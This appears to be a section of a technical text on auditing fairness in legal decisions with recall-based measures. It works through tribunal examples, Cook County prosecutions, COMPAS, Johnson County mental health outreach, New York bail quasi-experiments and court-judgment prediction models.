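|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 70% |
| Women | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 70% |
| Both sexes | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Recall is equal between the sexes and between groups A and B, but it is 20 points lower for women in B than for women in A. The interval for that gap runs from about 2 to 38 points. Adding age or disability to the comparison would divide the same cases into even smaller cells.

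When there are many groups, auditors often report the difference between the highest and lowest recall. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this figure exaggerates the true disparity, because chance pushes some estimates up and others down. If a tribunal had a true recall of 70% in each of ten groups, and the auditor had 50 entitled applicants from each, the highest and lowest estimates would differ by about 20 points on average.

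Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of recall across groups and subtracting the part expected from sampling error. In the example with ten groups, each estimate has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which accounts for all the expected variance, so the corrected figure would average zero. When they use the bootstrap, they subtract a second term because redrawing the cases adds more random variation. On a dataset of incomes, the usual measures showed statistically significant disparities between groups, but the corrected one did not.

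Intervals for every group at least let readers see which comparisons are weak. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of methods for correcting vendor-controlled early warning systems, calculated 216 bootstrap intervals, each from 5,000 redraws. The smallest group had 42 people, all of unknown gender. The audit held each method's learned settings fixed, so the intervals reflect uncertainty about the test cases but not how much the results would change if the methods were retrained.

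### Differences and ratios

An auditor can report the tribunal's gap as a difference of 20 points or as a ratio of 60% to 80%, which is 0.75. The difference shows how many people the gap affects: raising recall by 20 points in B would mean ten more grants to its 50 entitled applicants. A ratio needs its own interval, which the auditor calculates from the logarithm of the ratio. The standard error of that logarithm is

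√((1 − r_A)/(n_A r_A) + (1 − r_B)/(n_B r_B))

For the tribunal, this gives an interval from 0.59 to 0.96. With half as many cases, the interval would run from 0.53 to 1.06 and include 1, the value for equal recall.

The choice between comparing recalls by difference or by ratio matters more when recall is low for every group. Imagine an outreach programme with 500 places that reaches 162 of 600 white people in need and 72 of 400 non-white people in need. Recall is 27% and 18%, a difference of nine points, but a white person in need is 1.5 times as likely to get a place. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) prefer the ratio of recalls for programmes like this. They note that a ratio of false negative rates would be hard to interpret, because a programme with few places misses most people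 in need even if its predictions are good. In the example, the programme misses 73% of white people in need and 82% of non-white people in need, so the ratio of those rates is only 1.12.

Any of these figures can mislead when reported alone, even if it is accurate. An auditor avoids most of this problem by reporting each group's recall and number of favourable labels, from which readers can calculate the difference, the ratio and both intervals.

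### Cook County: past decisions as labels

Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, made an early attempt to apply the criterion to court records. They used public data from the prosecutor's office in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and limited the study to Black and white defendants in narcotics and theft cases. They examined two favourable outcomes. One was a "free bond", which lets a defendant leave jail before trial without paying. The other was a charge reduction, which in their data meant pleading guilty to a less serious class of offence than the original charge. For each outcome, they had about 35,000 narcotics cases and more than 12,000 theft cases.

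Sargent and Weber trained a model to predict the recorded outcomes and called it a "typical" judge. They then trained "fair" judges on the same data under constraints such as equality of opportunity, and compared the models on a held-out quarter of the cases. They did not calculate the recall of the officials themselves. The models used seven features: the class of the charge, the title of the offence, the defendant's age, the arresting agency, the judge, and two that identified the statute. The features did not include race, gender or prior convictions.

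The table gives the recall gaps, in percentage points, for models trained on the data in their original proportions. Logistic regression combines the features in a single weighted formula, and gradient boosting combines many small decision trees.

| Model and outcome | Gap for the "typical" judge | Gap under equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, charge reduction, narcotics | 1.4 | 4.5 |
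| Logistic regression, charge reduction, theft | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| Logistic regression, free bond, narcotics | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Logistic regression, free bond, theft | 10.8 | 0.6 |
| Gradient boosting, charge reduction, narcotics | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Gradient boosting, charge reduction, theft | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| Gradient boosting, free bond, narcotics | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Gradient boosting, free bond, theft | 0.9 | 0.9 |

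The constraint reduced the gap in five of the eight comparisons and left one unchanged. The gap grew in the two narcotics comparisons for charge reduction, from 1.4 to 4.5 points under logistic regression and from 1.8 to 2.8 under gradient boosting. These gaps were already small, and a constraint that holds on the training cases need not hold on new ones. Sargent and Weber report absolute values, so the gap may also have switched direction to favour the other group.

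Sampling error could also explain part of the change. The held-out narcotics data contain roughly 4,200 cases with a charge reduction. If a quarter of these defendants belonged to the smaller group and recall was about 60%, the 95% interval for each estimated gap would extend about 3.4 points on either side. Sargent and Weber give no intervals and do not report separate gaps for race and gender.

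Sargent and Weber also trained models on balanced data, removing cases at random until favourable and unfavourable outcomes were equally common. This reduced the gaps on average. In the theft data for charge reduction, the outcomes were already split 51% to 49%, so balancing removed less than 2% of the cases. Yet the gap for the "typical" judge under logistic regression fell from 12.4 points to 3.4. Such a small change in the data should hardly affect the gap, so the estimates were probably unstable, perhaps because they depended heavily on which cases fell into the test set. Sargent and Weber suggest that the large number of Black men in the data contributed to the bias, but balancing the outcomes does not test this because it barely changes the data's racial composition.

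In their results, false positive rates could still differ widely between groups, because equality of opportunity does not constrain them. For free bonds in narcotics cases, gradient boosting on balanced data reached a recall gap of only 0.1 points under the constraint, but the gap in false positive rates was 18.1 points, up from 16.4 without the constraint.

The harder problem is that the labels come from officials' past decisions. A defendant counts as deserving a free bond if a judge granted one, and as deserving a charge reduction if the plea bargain included one. High recall therefore means only that the model's predictions usually match the officials' lenient decisions. As in the tribunal example, equal recall on such labels cannot show that the officials were unbiased, because the calculation leaves out the people they wrongly refused.

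A gap on such labels shows that the model predicts favourable decisions less successfully in one group, but it doesn't show that the judges were biased. Judges may have been less consistent with that group, or may have relied more on facts missing from the seven features, such as a defendant's record. Sargent and Weber say they do not evaluate how accurate the "typical" and "fair" judges are. They suggest future work could examine outcomes such as repeat offences and missed court dates, which would at least provide a standard separate from the decisions under review.

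### COMPAS: arrests as labels

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists matched COMPAS risk scores for pretrial defendants in Broward County, Florida, with later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the tool labels scores of 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica counted every higher score as a prediction of reoffending and defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

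With "low risk" as the favourable outcome and "no new arrest" as the favourable label, its counts give these figures.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with no new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, low-risk ratings | 990 | 1,139 |
| True positive rate | 55% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Precision of a low-risk rating | 990/1,522 = 65% | 1,139/1,600 = 71% |

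Among defendants with no new arrest, white defendants were 21 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk rating. The 95% interval runs from about 18 to 25 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. ProPublica emphasised the corresponding error rates, which were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio of recalls is 0.72. The false positive rates in this coding also favour white defendants, since almost half of the white defendants with a new arrest had been rated low-risk.

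Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, rejected the conclusion. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that ProPublica used statistics that do not account for the different reoffending rates of Black and white defendants. The company argued that the tool was about equally accurate for both groups and that its ratings satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures partly support both claims. The score ranked defendants by risk about equally well in each group. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. The gap was larger for low-risk ratings, which were correct for 65% of the Black defendants and 71% of the white defendants who received them.

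Chouldechova's identity makes it possible to check how far the base rates go towards explaining the ratio of 1.9. In these data, the identity splits the ratio into three factors:

1.91 = 1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38

The first factor comes from the difference in arrest rates. The second reduces the disparity, because higher-risk ratings were slightly more precise for Black defendants. The third arises because, among defendants with a new arrest, 72% of Black defendants and 52% of white defendants had a higher-risk rating. The difference in arrest rates is the largest factor, but the arithmetic doesn't separate causes, because a common cutoff tends to produce a higher detection rate in a group with more high scores.

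In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica denies that its analysis ignored base rates. One argument cites a regression comparing defendants with the same age, gender, criminal history and later record of arrest. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher-risk score. This resembles comparing recall among similar cases, but the regression included only a few of the facts that might affect a score. In the same regression, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to receive a higher-risk score, so a tool can produce large differences between people through a factor many would accept, such as age.

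ProPublica also reported each group's likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so a higher-risk rating was weaker evidence of a future arrest for Black defendants. The formula doesn't include the base rate, but infra-marginality still affects the ratio because the "higher risk" category combines scores from 5 to 10, and the two groups have different mixes of those scores.

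Northpointe also objected to treating medium scores as high risk. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the disparity grew, and Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as comparable white defendants to be rated high risk.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a more serious error in the data. The dataset contained too many people with a new arrest, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. This affected the precision figures but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. Recall for the low-risk rating is not affected by this kind of error because it is calculated only from defendants with no new arrest.

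Recall is still sensitive to the difference between arrests and offences. Suppose police had missed 200 reoffenders among the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest but none among the Black defendants, and COMPAS rated those 200 people low-risk as often as it did white defendants with a new arrest. Without them, recall for white defendants would be 81% and the gap would be 26 points. Other patterns of policing could have the opposite effect. The selective labels problem also arises, because people in jail have fewer chances to be arrested again.

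### Johnson County: recall in a programme that offers help

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in Johnson County, Kansas, that uses predictions of future jail bookings to offer help to people with mental health needs after they leave jail. The county's crisis team can approach 100 more people a month. It chooses them from about 8,000 residents who left jail in the past three years and have some record of mental health or substance use problems.

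The favourable outcome is a place on the outreach list, and the target label is a new jail booking within a year. Recall is therefore the share of people booked again within the year who were already on the list. Rodolfa and colleagues chose recall because places are scarce, and they wanted people in need to have the same chance of a place whatever their race or ethnicity.

They trained models on county records from the jail, police, ambulance service, health department and mental health centre. To imitate real use, they trained each model only on information available before a given date and tested it on bookings over the following year. In the last of these tests, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail, a precision nearly five times the overall return rate.

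The selections were much less even. In their 2020 study of this problem, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani used lists of 500 people, enough for about four months of outreach. White people who later returned to jail were selected at a rate 50% higher than non-white people who did. In the models chosen over successive periods, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people.

The researchers closed the gap by giving each group its own score threshold. Using an earlier cohort with known outcomes, they ranked the people in each group by score. For each person, they calculated the share of the group's returns to jail accounted for by that person and everyone ranked above them. They then merged the groups into one list, ordered by this share from lowest to highest, and took the first 500 people. They counted how many of the 500 came from each group and used those counts as the number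 of places for each group in the next cohort.

In the invented example with 500 places, bringing recall to about 23% in both groups would mean 22 fewer successful selections among white people and 22 more among non-white people. If people near the two thresholds were equally likely to return to jail, the total number of successful selections would stay at 234 and precision would not change. If the people added to the list were less likely to return than those they replaced, precision would fall.

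In Johnson County, the adjustment lowered precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models in the first test. In later cohorts, it brought the ratio of white to Black recall close to 1. The 2020 study also covered housing inspections in San Jose, school dropout in El Salvador and crowdfunding for US classrooms, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of these cases.

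Rodolfa and colleagues offer two possible reasons why equalizing recall reduced accuracy so little in the 2020 study. With few places, the thresholds lie among people with high scores, so many people on either side of each threshold will return to jail. The model may also have predicted returns about equally well in each group at that level. They expect a larger loss of accuracy where a programme has more places or the data are much less informative about one group. In the later Johnson County analysis, the model's ROC curves were similar among people with the highest scores but diverged lower down, where predictions were worse for Black people than for white or Hispanic people. This suggests that unequally informative data could also be a problem there.

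Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, varied more between periods. The researchers also tried choosing the best model for each group separately, but this often failed to equalise recall for Hispanic people. With so few cases, the researchers were prone to pick a model that had done well by chance. When they resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20% of the cohort, choosing separate models performed about as well as using one model for everyone.

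Whether equal recall means equal access to help depends on how well a new booking indicates need. Some evidence comes from a field trial in which the county randomly assigned eligible people at high, medium and low risk to receive the additional outreach or only its existing services. In the high-risk tier, outreach raised the share of people using the county's mental health services by 10.8 percentage points, from 16%. The share with an arrest fell by 6 points and the share with a new booking by 3.7, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. Outreach increased service use most in this tier, which gives some support to using risk to allocate places. The trial did not test the separate thresholds, so the evidence for those comes from historical records.

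A booking is still an imperfect sign of need. Someone with a severe mental illness who stays out of jail has an unfavourable label and so is left out of the recall calculation. The label also counts bookings on warrants for missed court dates, which ProPublica excluded from its definition of reoffending. County staff wanted to include these bookings because a reminder or other help may prevent many of them.

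As with the minor drug prosecutions in the earlier bail example, policing can change recall here by changing who is counted. If police book more members of one group for minor offences unrelated to mental health, and the programme has selected few of these people, the group's measured recall falls. Setting group thresholds to equalise recall would then give the group more places. Those places might go to people with untreated illness or to people whose main problem is frequent contact with the police, and the recall figures would not show which.

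## Quasi-experiments: bail decisions in New York City

An auditor of bail decisions cannot calculate recall for release directly, because the calculation has to include detained defendants who would have committed no misconduct if released, and nobody knows who they are. This is called the selective labels problem. Dropping detained defendants from the data doesn't help, because everyone left was released and the judges' recall would be 100% in every group.

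Another option is to predict the missing labels with a model. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this as an alternative to what it calls the naive approach of measuring disparities only among accepted people. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) found that the predictions of bail models can vary significantly with the method used to fill in the labels. A model trained on released defendants may also underestimate the risk of detained ones, because judges notice things at a hearing that are not in the file.

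The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimate how common misconduct would be in each racial group if judges released everyone. They show that these estimates are enough to calculate both error rates without guessing individual labels.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studies 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges decided between November 2008 and November 2013. It defines misconduct as missing a required court appearance or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended.

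The study is a quasi-experiment because something close to chance, rather than a researcher, assigned people to treatments. A rota assigned judges to shifts, and most defendants had their bail hearing shortly after arrest, so they had little control over which judge they got. Judges who worked in the same court at the same time therefore saw similar defendants on average. If one judge released more people than another, it was probably because that judge was more lenient.

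The method first calculates two figures for each judge and each race, adjusted for court and time: the share of defendants the judge released, and the share of those released who committed misconduct. More lenient judges tend to have higher misconduct rates among the people they release, because they release riskier defendants too. The method then fits a line or curve through these points and extends it to a release rate of 100%, where the misconduct rate among released defendants would equal the rate for the whole group.

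For example, suppose judges who release 70% of a group see misconduct from 24% of those they release. For judges who release 80% and 90%, the figures are 27% and 30%. A straight line through these points reaches 33% at a release rate of 100%, so 67 of every 100 defendants would commit no misconduct if all were released. Of the 80 defendants released by a judge with an 80% release rate, 73%, or 58.4, commit no misconduct, so that judge's recall is 58.4/67, or 87%.

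With μ for the share of a group who would commit misconduct if released, the two rates are

true positive rate = (share of the group released without misconduct)/(1 − μ)

false positive rate = (share of the group released who commit misconduct)/μ

Court records supply both numerators, so only μ is missing. Arnold and colleagues' main estimates of μ are 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants, based on a flexible curve. Fitting a straight line instead gives 33.8% and 40.0%.

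### The gap among judges

The paper's online appendix converts the main estimates into numbers of defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit no misconduct | 186,250 | 175,120 |
| Of these, released | 159,296 (85.5%) | 145,528 (83.1%) |
| Would commit misconduct | 98,348 | 135,468 |
| Of these, released | 58,425 (59.4%) | 70,952 (52.4%) |
| All released | 76.5% | 69.7% |

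Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Part of this difference arises because a larger share of Black defendants would have committed misconduct. To remove that part, Arnold and colleagues compare defendants with the same misconduct potential and average the two gaps, weighting them by the share of all defendants in each category:

60.7% × 2.4 points + 39.3% × 7.0 points = 4.2 points

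So 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap in release rates remain when comparing defendants with equal misconduct potential. Arnold and colleagues call this remaining gap disparate impact, after the US legal doctrine on unjustified effects of neutral rules. Closing it would have meant releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year, or detaining that many more white defendants. About 87% of the judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants with equal misconduct potential.

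Only the 2.4-point gap is a difference in true positive rates. Two thirds of the 4.2 points come from the difference in false positive rates, which equality of opportunity does not constrain. Arnold and colleagues call their separate estimates of the two gaps imprecise, so the combined figure is more reliable than either part.

### Omitted and included variables

A comparison of overall release rates can suffer from omitted-variable bias, which arises when a study leaves out a factor related to both race and the decision. In an example from the online appendix, a judge releases 80% of defendants who would commit no misconduct and 20% of those who would, whatever their group. In one group, 75 of 100 defendants would commit no misconduct, compared with 25 of 100 in the other. The judge therefore releases 65 people from the first group and 35 from the second. This 30-point gap would disappear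 if the same share of each group would commit misconduct.

Researchers often try to fix this by comparing defendants with similar charges and criminal histories. But those controls can introduce included-variable bias, as comparing asylum seekers with the same documents could. If police search members of one group more often, its members will have more convictions than equally risky people in the other group, and judges who rely on records will detain more of that group. Comparing people with the same record hides this effect of unequal policing.

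In New York, controlling for charges and criminal history reduced the overall gap in release rates from 6.8 percentage points to 5.2, and the gap at equal misconduct potential from 4.2 points to 3.5. Arnold and colleagues prefer the 4.2-point figure because, in their view, a criminal record matters in a bail decision only as evidence of future misconduct, so it gives no further reason to detain anyone once the comparison holds misconduct potential fixed.

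Judges don't know anyone's misconduct potential, so a judge who applies one standard to everyone can still produce a gap through infra-marginality. Arnold and colleagues deliberately count such gaps as disparate impact, so their 4.2-point gap does not by itself show that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

### Whether judges used different standards

To look for a stricter standard, Arnold and colleagues fitted a model in which each judge sees an imperfect signal of misconduct potential and releases anyone whose estimated risk is below a threshold, which can differ by race. Marginal defendants are those the judge was only just willing to release. If a judge applies the same threshold to everyone, marginal defendants of each race should commit misconduct equally often.

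The estimated misconduct rate was 65.1% for marginal white defendants and 57.6% for marginal Black defendants, which suggests that judges accepted more risk from white defendants. The difference has a standard error of 3.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from about zero to 15 points. This evidence of a double standard is weaker than the evidence of a gap between defendants with equal misconduct potential, and it depends on the model's assumptions about how judges assess risk.

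The model also shows that equal standards would not produce equal release rates among defendants with the same misconduct potential. In the model, white defendants are originally 4.7 percentage points more likely to be released than Black defendants with the same potential. If judges removed the double standard by changing how many Black defendants they released, the gap would reverse to 4.2 points in favor of Black defendants. If judges instead changed how many white defendants they released, the reversed gap would be 0.6 points.

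The reversal happens because judges' signals are less precise for Black defendants. When the signal is weak, a judge relies more on the group's average risk, which is low enough for release. Less informative evidence therefore helps Black defendants here, whereas it hurt group B in the earlier tribunal examples, where a typical applicant fell short of the standard for a grant.

### An algorithm that is not given race

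In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the same approach to software. They trained a model on released defendants to predict misconduct from details of the current charge and criminal history, without using race, ethnicity or gender. The model recommended release for the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, the same share that judges had released.

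The model recommended release for white defendants at a rate 10.4 percentage points higher than for Black defendants, and 7.9 points of that gap remained between defendants with equal misconduct potential. A simpler model, based on a risk tool that many US courts use, had a gap of 6.7 points. Leaving out race did not prevent a disparity, because other features in the files were correlated with race.

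This calculation needs one more estimate for each group: the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. Arnold and colleagues obtained it by a second extrapolation across judges. The result was 0.226 for white defendants and 0.213 for Black defendants. Dividing by the share who would commit misconduct gives the false positive rates:

white defendants: 0.226/0.346 = 65%

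Black defendants: 0.213/0.436 = 49%

Among people who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would therefore release white defendants at a rate about 16 points higher than Black defendants. The same published figures imply that it would release about 85% of white defendants and 83% of Black defendants who would commit none. Equality of opportunity concerns this second difference, a recall gap of roughly 2.5 points that was not statistically significant. According to the paper's online appendix, the recall gap was significant only when the algorithm released a small share of defendants, while the gap among people who would commit misconduct stayed large at most release rates.

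Arnold and colleagues also checked how much selective labels would have distorted a simpler audit. Using only released defendants, they found a gap 1.2 points smaller. They conclude that selective labels could cause only a small bias in New York. Courts that detain a larger share of defendants have more missing labels, so the bias might be larger there.

### Whether the criterion misses discrimination

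Arnold and colleagues conclude that a test of equality of opportunity may miss a broader form of discrimination. This counts against the criterion only if the true recall gap is close to zero, which the data do not establish. The estimated gap of 2.5 points is statistically insignificant, but that could be because the extrapolation is imprecise. If the estimate is right, about 4,400 Black defendants over the five years would have stayed in jail because the algorithm's recall was lower for them than for white defendants.

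People who would commit misconduct would also need a claim to equal treatment, and there is a good case that they have one. None of them has yet done what the algorithm predicts, the court has not convicted them of the current charge, and the misconduct may be no worse than a missed hearing. Judges released more than half of such defendants, so in practice they did not reserve release for people who would comply. A court that gives defendants the benefit of the doubt should not give it more readily to white defendants.

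Someone who thinks only compliant defendants have a claim to release will see the 16-point gap as a difference in mistaken leniency. On that view, the criterion misses no injustice to defendants, though it still leaves out the effects on victims. Anyone who objects to the gap can use equalized odds instead.

The 16-point gap would also have to reflect unfair treatment rather than infra-marginality, the effect of applying a common threshold to groups with different risks. The algorithm's recommendations tracked misconduct potential more closely for Black defendants, so infra-marginality could explain at least part of the gap.

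The measured disparities also depend on how defendants are labeled. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some Black defendants in the misconduct category belong in the no-misconduct category. Correcting their labels would move some of the disparity from the false positive rates into recall, where a test for equality of opportunity could detect it.

### Building an algorithm from the same data

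In later work, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the extrapolated figures to remove such gaps from risk scores. They work with linear scores, which add up points for features such as earlier convictions. For each feature, they estimate how much Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential differ. Multiplying each difference by the feature's weight and adding the results gives the gap in scores:

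gap in risk scores = sum over all features of (weight × difference at equal misconduct potential)

Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and a conviction adds 20 points to a risk score out of 100. This feature alone raises Black defendants' average score by 2 points relative to those white defendants. The correction subtracts 0.1 from the conviction variable for every Black defendant. After similar corrections to the other features, any linear score built from the corrected features has the same average for Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

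In the 2024 manuscript of the paper, a conventional model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The corrected model removed this difference and reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 12.1%. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for selective labels, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the racial gap therefore made the predictions slightly less accurate, though Arnold and colleagues call the overall result a rare "free lunch".

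The method equalizes average scores, so a recall gap may remain when a court applies a threshold to the scores to make decisions. The method also requires the algorithm to use race explicitly, and Arnold and colleagues say the legality of this is unclear.

### How much depends on the extrapolation

No judge in New York released everyone, so the curves have to extend beyond the data. Arnold and colleagues therefore also calculate the range of possible misconduct rates. Judges detained 23.3% of white defendants, and 20.4% of all white defendants were released and committed misconduct. The rate for the whole group would be 20.4% if none of the detained people would have committed misconduct, and 43.7% if all of them would have. For Black defendants, the range is 23.1% to 53.6%.

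Records from lenient judges narrow these ranges because fewer outcomes are missing. At a release rate of 80%, the gap at equal misconduct potential must lie between 2 and 9 points, and at 90% it must lie between 4 and 7. The main estimates are that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. With the estimate for white defendants held fixed, the gap would disappear only if the share for Black defendants were 51.6%.

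In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) reanalysed the New York data without assuming a particular curve. The March 2026 version calculates every value of the gap that is consistent with random assignment and with judges affecting misconduct only through release. It does not assume that judges agree on which defendants are riskiest. The resulting range is only moderately wider than the range of Arnold and colleagues' estimates, and its confidence interval excludes zero. The main finding therefore does not result from the choice of curve, though the reanalysis uses the same definition of misconduct and the same combined measure of the two gaps.

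The assignment of judges also has to be close enough to random. Arnold and colleagues' tests did not reject this, though some came close to doing so. When they allowed judges' behaviour to vary more flexibly over time, the estimated gap was similar but too imprecise to rule out zero. A judge could affect misconduct in ways other than the release decision, for instance by setting a bail payment that gives a released defendant a stronger reason to return to court. Studies of similar settings found no such effect from the amount of bail.

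### Estimates without observed misconduct

Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) had less information in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*. Their 1,990 cases from Prince William County, Virginia, do not record what any defendant did after the bail decision, even those who were released. They treat both a risk tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as imperfect measurements of whether the defendant would reoffend or miss court, and use a statistical model to estimate this hidden outcome and the error rates together.

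The model estimates that judges wrongly detained 39.7% of white defendants and 51.4% of Black defendants who would have complied. Recall for release is therefore 60.3% for white defendants and 48.6% for Black defendants, a gap of 11.7 percentage points.

These figures depend much more on assumptions than the New York results do. The model predicts the hidden outcome from missed court dates, unemployment, drug history and violent arrests, and assumes that race makes no further difference. If Black and white defendants with the same four features differ in actual risk for some other reason, the model will count the judges' response to that difference as error. It also assumes that the risk tool does better than chance. Some estimates are extreme. Among Black defendants who would fail to comply despite a recommendation of release, the model estimates that judges detained 100%. Hochstedler Webb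 and colleagues had no observed outcomes to check such results against.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (draft of October 2026), Liu, Molinari and Velez study what an auditor can conclude about sets of possible algorithms. They ask whether some alternative could be fairer than the current algorithm without being less accurate for either group. In some cases, they can construct an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

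That result measures fairness by demographic parity, which needs no target label, so it does not remove the uncertainty about recall. Liu and colleagues' more general results assume that, among people with the same recorded features, those with missing labels are no different from the rest. This is doubtful for bail, since a judge may detain someone for a reason that is not in the records. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied their methods to data.

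### Misconduct risk as the only legitimate factor

The New York studies all assume that misconduct risk is the only legitimate factor in a bail decision. Without this assumption, judges could be treating defendants of equal misconduct potential differently because of some other factor that the law allows. The assumption fits bail better than most legal decisions, because judges at a bail hearing are not supposed to assess guilt or punishment.

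The definition of misconduct is still open to dispute. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, but the main measure of misconduct also includes new arrests. Arnold and colleagues found similar gaps when they counted only missed court appearances or only new arrests. When they counted only arrests for violent crimes, the gap rose to 6.8 points. All of these measures weight the events they include equally, so none can show whether judges reasonably gave more weight to preventing the worst crimes.

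In the New York sample, 16% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants faced a violent charge. If the law also allowed judges to consider the seriousness of the current charge for its own sake, controlling for the charge would be appropriate, and part of the drop from 4.2 points to 3.5 would reflect a legitimate factor rather than the included-variable bias that Arnold and colleagues see. The quasi-experiment supplies the missing misconduct rates, but it cannot determine which interpretation of the drop is correct.

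Arnold and colleagues suggest applying their method to other officials who receive cases nearly at random, including benefits examiners. The method requires a known legal objective and an outcome that shows whether the people the officials approved were qualified. Releasing a defendant produces such an outcome, but granting asylum does not, because nobody learns what would have happened to the refugee at home. In disability cases, experts could re-examine the approved claims and usually the refused ones too. If they re-examined both, the agency would not need to extrapolate.

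## Experiments on models that read legal texts

### Predicting a judgment from its text

Most tribunals explain their decisions in prose, so researchers train models to read a case text and predict the outcome, a task called legal judgment prediction. At the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, the favourable outcome is a finding of a violation. In refugee cases it is a grant of asylum, and in employment cases a win for the claimant. A case that involves several Convention articles or employment claims has a label for each one, so researchers can also calculate recall for each one.

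The labels come from the courts' decisions, so recall, as in the Cook County study, measures how often the model reproduces favourable decisions, whether or not they were correct. The text usually comes from the published judgment, because researchers can rarely obtain claim forms or case files. Judges write the judgment after deciding the case, so its wording can reflect the result.

### European Court of Human Rights cases

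Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, assembled four datasets of court cases to compare how well models perform for different groups. Their European Court data contain 11,000 cases. A small language model reads the facts of each case and predicts which Convention articles the Court found the state had violated. The benchmark reports macro-F1 for each group. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

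F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the labels, so a rarely violated article counts as much as a common one.

| Group | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Cases against Central and Eastern European states | 70.2% |
| Cases against other states | 48.7% |
| Female applicants | 60.6% |
| Male applicants | 54.4% |

Both gaps are somewhat uncertain. Chalkidis and colleagues report a gap between the sexes of 16.2 points in their text but 6.2 in their results table. Their comparison of training methods implies scores of 61.5% and 44.9% for the two groups of states with the same standard method, which is a gap of about 17 points instead of 21.5.

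These F1 scores don't determine the true positive rates. A true positive rate (recall) of 80% with a precision of 60% gives an F1 of 69%, and so does a recall of 60% with a precision of 80%, so two groups could have equal F1 and a recall gap of 20 points. F1 also depends on the base rate. A classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate in both groups has an F1 of 84% where half the cases are positive, but only 76% where a quarter are. Chalkidis and colleagues grouped the states as they did largely because the Court finds far more violations by Eastern European states, so base rates may explain part of the gap in F1 between the groups.

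One study deliberately compared overall performance, defining a fair classifier as one that performs about equally well for every group. It argued that requiring equal error rates often conflicts with the rule of law. Training methods designed to reduce differences between groups did not consistently do better than ordinary training.

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, measured fairness separately for each Convention article. The Stereotype Content Model (SCM) is a theory from social psychology that people judge groups by their perceived warmth and competence. The researchers further trained LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal documents, with a penalty that pushed apart its internal representations of opposites such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "capable" and "incapable". They aimed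 to weaken stereotypes without having to list the groups they affect.

In this study, a positive label means that the applicant alleged a violation of an article, not that the Court found one. High recall therefore shows that the model identifies the articles a complaint relied on. Equal recall would mean that it does so equally often for each group, which is a much weaker result than equal treatment of people with valid complaints.

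El Kacemi and colleagues report three metrics. Demographic parity difference is the gap in the rate of positive predictions, and disparate impact is the ratio of those rates. Equalized odds difference is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. Readers cannot calculate the true positive rates from these metrics, but the gap between those rates can be no larger than the equalized odds difference. For Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, the equalized odds difference between the two ethnicity groups was 4 points in one training run, so the measured gap in true positive rates was at most 4 points. For Article 6, the right to a fair trial, the equalized odds difference was 46 points, with a 95% interval from 16 to 79, so the measured gap in true positive rates could have been anywhere from zero to 46 points.

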